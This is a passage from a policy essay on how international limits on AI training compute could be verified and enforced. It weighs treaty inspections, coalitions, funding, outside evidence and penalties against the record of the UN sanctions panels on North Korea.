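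If the site were in the United States, the same coalition would probably never open a case. China could organise a rival coalition. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, 10 African countries and 12 Asian ones, signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The organization's stated purpose is cooperation and global governance, not investigation. A team drawn from its members would include the regions missing from the MSMT, but it would have no access to American sales records. The two coalitions might then accuse each other's leading members, and other countries would have little way to judge between them.

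The draft treaty gives the most duties to the accused party. Any party could raise a concern, and the accused would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the accuser could ask for a "challenge inspection". Once the Executive Council called for one, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Even if the Council decided instantly, inspectors might not get in for six days, which is long enough for two prohibited training runs.

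But the Council would consist of the United States and China and would have to decide by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centre. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty a challenge inspection requested by a member state goes ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours. Copying that rule would remove the accused state's veto, although states might still hesitate to request inspections. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

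The draft partly makes up for the consensus rule by having the United States and China each run a separate verification effort with their own intelligence services. The technical body must give both countries everything it receives, so neither could keep the evidence from the other. A refusal to admit inspectors would also look suspicious. Smaller countries would still have to decide which rival to trust.

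Full sharing could also expose the engineer. The draft requires the technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities and offers them asylum, but it also forbids the body to "filter or withhold information" from the United States or China. Unless the treaty states plainly that protecting identities takes priority, an engineer reporting on one of those governments would be safer going to a foreign intelligence service.

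Belfield's export ban would do little in this case. The United States designs most of the chips, and the other suppliers depend on it for their security. China already faces export controls, and Belfield thought an agency was more likely to form without China than with it. The ban would put more pressure on countries that import chips but do not make them, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

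On balance, the treaty body is the best of the three for this case, but only if the accused cannot veto the inspection. The coalition is the most likely to produce a report without a new agreement between the two powers. A Council panel looks like the worst choice, even though it would start with the most authority.

### A mandate that does not lapse by default

A state under investigation has a reason to shut down the body investigating it, and it can do so if it can block the vote to renew that body's mandate, as Russia did with the North Korea panel in 2024. A body that monitors AI computing power should therefore continue unless a large majority votes to close it.

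The draft treaty formally meets this test because it has unlimited duration. The technical body's leadership is less secure, because its Director-General serves a four-year term, can serve a second, and needs the Executive Council's approval for each. If China or the United States rejected every candidate, the body could have a mandate but no head, much as the Iran panel had a mandate but no experts. A clause keeping the old Director-General in office until the Council agreed on a successor would prevent this.

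The case for end dates is stronger for limits on compute than for most sanctions, because the limits are likely to go out of date as training methods improve. The draft's review conferences, held every three years, partly address this, since members could change the rules without voting on whether to keep the monitoring body. But a cautious government may still insist on a way out before it signs. Letting that government leave the treaty would be safer than letting it close the monitoring body for everyone else.

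### Money that one state cannot cut off

A monitoring body that can't pay its inspectors has effectively closed. In the draft treaty, the members of the Executive Council provide the regular budget and also have to agree on its size. With two members paying equal shares, either could halve the funding by withholding its payment. If all parties paid on roughly the UN's current scale, where the American share is 22% and the Chinese share about 20%, losing either contribution would remove about a fifth of the funding. A reserve equal to one year's spending would then cover the gap for almost five years.

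Another possibility is to charge chip manufacturers a small fee instead of billing governments. A fee of $10 on each of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in Epoch AI's count would have raised about $200 million, at roughly 0.03% of the price of a $31,000 chip. But Nvidia, the largest manufacturer, is an American company, so the US government could still stop it from paying.

Governments that pay for a body also have a legitimate interest in how it spends the money, and the threat to withhold funds can curb waste. Protecting the budget completely would remove that threat. A budget fixed for several years, with outside auditors, would still let members cut funding later but would make it harder for an accused state to do so during a case.

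### Evidence that does not depend on the accused

North Korea kept the panel's experts out, but they could still use records from ships, banks and insurers in other countries. Investigators of a data centre need similar outside evidence, because an accused state that controls all the evidence can block the investigation by withholding it.

Wasil and colleagues sort ten ways of verifying an AI agreement by whose cooperation each one needs. Satellites, energy data, customs records, financial records and whistleblowers need little or no help from the suspected state. Inspections need its permission, and tracking built into the chips needs the manufacturers' help. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews with employees to keep employers from isolating potential whistleblowers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024)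 prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find.

Good leads matter because the draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If 10 out of 1,000 suspicious buildings hold undeclared chips, inspecting 20 at random would have only about an 18% chance of finding at least one of the 10.

Evidence gathered without the accused's help often comes from its rivals. An investigator of China would rely heavily on American intelligence, and this kind of reliance made the North Korea panel's choice of cases look one-sided. Factory records are less useful if the accused makes its own chips. Outside evidence may show that a data centre exists but can rarely show what it is computing. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification needs "some participation from monitored countries".

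Technology might reduce the need for a trusted investigator. The UN Scientific Advisory Board described data centres that rival states would build and guard together, and hardware that could confirm facts about a training run without revealing secrets. But the experts it consulted disagreed widely about whether hardware that rival governments could rely on was feasible, with views ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) also cautions that the methods it discusses vary in maturity. For now, an investigator would have to combine imperfect outside evidence with whatever access the accused allowed.

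### Notice before publication

The accused usually knows things that the investigator doesn't. A suspected underground data center might be a cryptocurrency mine, and chips that seem to be missing might be in a warehouse. A false accusation against a nuclear-armed state could also do damage that a correction wouldn't undo. An investigator should therefore show the accused its evidence before publishing, and include the reply in its report.

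A reply can also help establish who was responsible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) asks how an investigator could tell whether to blame a customer, a cloud company or a government, and suggests requiring cloud companies and governments to report breaches themselves. A government that had already reported the site could claim much more credibly that a private company had deceived it.

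Advance notice also gives a guilty state time to hide evidence. Moving 10,000 chips would be hard, since they would fill 1,250 servers and, at 23 servers per lorry, need more than 50 lorries. But deleting the records of what the chips had computed might take minutes. A warning therefore endangers evidence of how the site was used much more than evidence that it exists.

The investigator could reduce this risk by copying sales and customs records and ordering satellite images before it contacted the accused. It could also ask for an immediate pause. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out a series of increasingly burdensome responses to ambiguous evidence, starting with a request for clarification, followed by focused investigations, more intrusive checks, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. If a training run takes under three days, the investigator might have to request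 an explanation and a shutdown at the same time. An innocent operator would lose a few days' work, but a false public accusation would harm it more.

### Separating the facts from the penalty

People who oppose a penalty have a reason to dispute the facts that would trigger it. Russia and China questioned the American estimate of North Korea's oil imports when accepting it would have obliged them to stop selling fuel. The draft AI treaty would allow far harsher penalties. Its Executive Council would decide whether a party had broken the rules and could then recommend "Protective Actions", which range up to cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. A member that feared a war might deny that a data centre existed even if it thought the evidence was good.

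It would be better for the technical body to publish what it found and how sure it was, and for governments to decide separately what to do. The nuclear system works somewhat like this. The IAEA's inspectors establish the facts, and its board can report a violation to the Security Council. States and supplier groups, not the IAEA, apply export controls (*The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026).

The North Korea panel is also the best argument against relying on this separation, because it kept finding violations that the 1718 Committee seldom acted on. Penton-Voak, the panel's former coordinator, argued in 38 North that monitoring is worthwhile only when governments are committed to enforcing the rules. If nothing follows a finding, other states may even conclude that cheating is safe. One answer is to make minor consequences, such as more frequent inspections, automatic after a finding, and to leave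 sanctions and force to a political decision.

Separation also would not slow down a frightened government. The draft lets a party take Protective Actions on "credible evidence", with the Executive Council reviewing them afterwards. A government could therefore bomb a site before a technical body reached a finding, which often took UN panels months.

### How far the comparison holds

The panels monitored sanctions, which bind a country whether or not it agrees. North Korea rejected the sanctions, and the experts could not enforce any obligation it had to them, so they could infer very little from its refusal to admit them. A party to a compute treaty would have promised to accept inspectors. Turning them away would break that promise, and other parties could reasonably treat the refusal as evidence against it. The panels' trouble in getting answers is therefore a poor guide to how well a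 treaty body would do, at least at first.

Relying on consent also has a weakness, because a state can withdraw it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the IAEA as a model partly because the agency found discrepancies in North Korea's nuclear declarations in the 1990s. But North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable its larger groups of chips. A state leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to comply, and the other parties would be left with sanctions or force.

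National export controls need the target's consent even less than UN sanctions do. The United States can refuse to sell chips without asking China or the Security Council, and American prosecutors can obtain a suspect's messages and put a smuggler on trial. Russia and China cannot veto their work, so the lessons about renewal and funding matter little for export controls. The lesson about fairness still applies, because a company that the government wrongly accuses of diversion may lose its suppliers long before a trial. Export controls also cannot deal with an undeclared data centre that belongs to the country imposing them.

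The harm from breaching AI computing limits may also differ from the harm of breaching sanctions. North Korea broke sanctions through many shipments over many years, so a report that arrived six months late could still help a bank or a customs officer stop the next shipment. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligent system could kill everyone, in which case a late report would be useless. Someone who thinks the danger grows more gradually has less reason to accept their five-day deadlines and pre-emptive strikes, and more reason to value a slower investigator that most countries trust.

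The United States and China, which would both have to agree to any such arrangement, have made little progress. In September 2026 the United States proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, but chip export controls were not part of the talks, according to Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.
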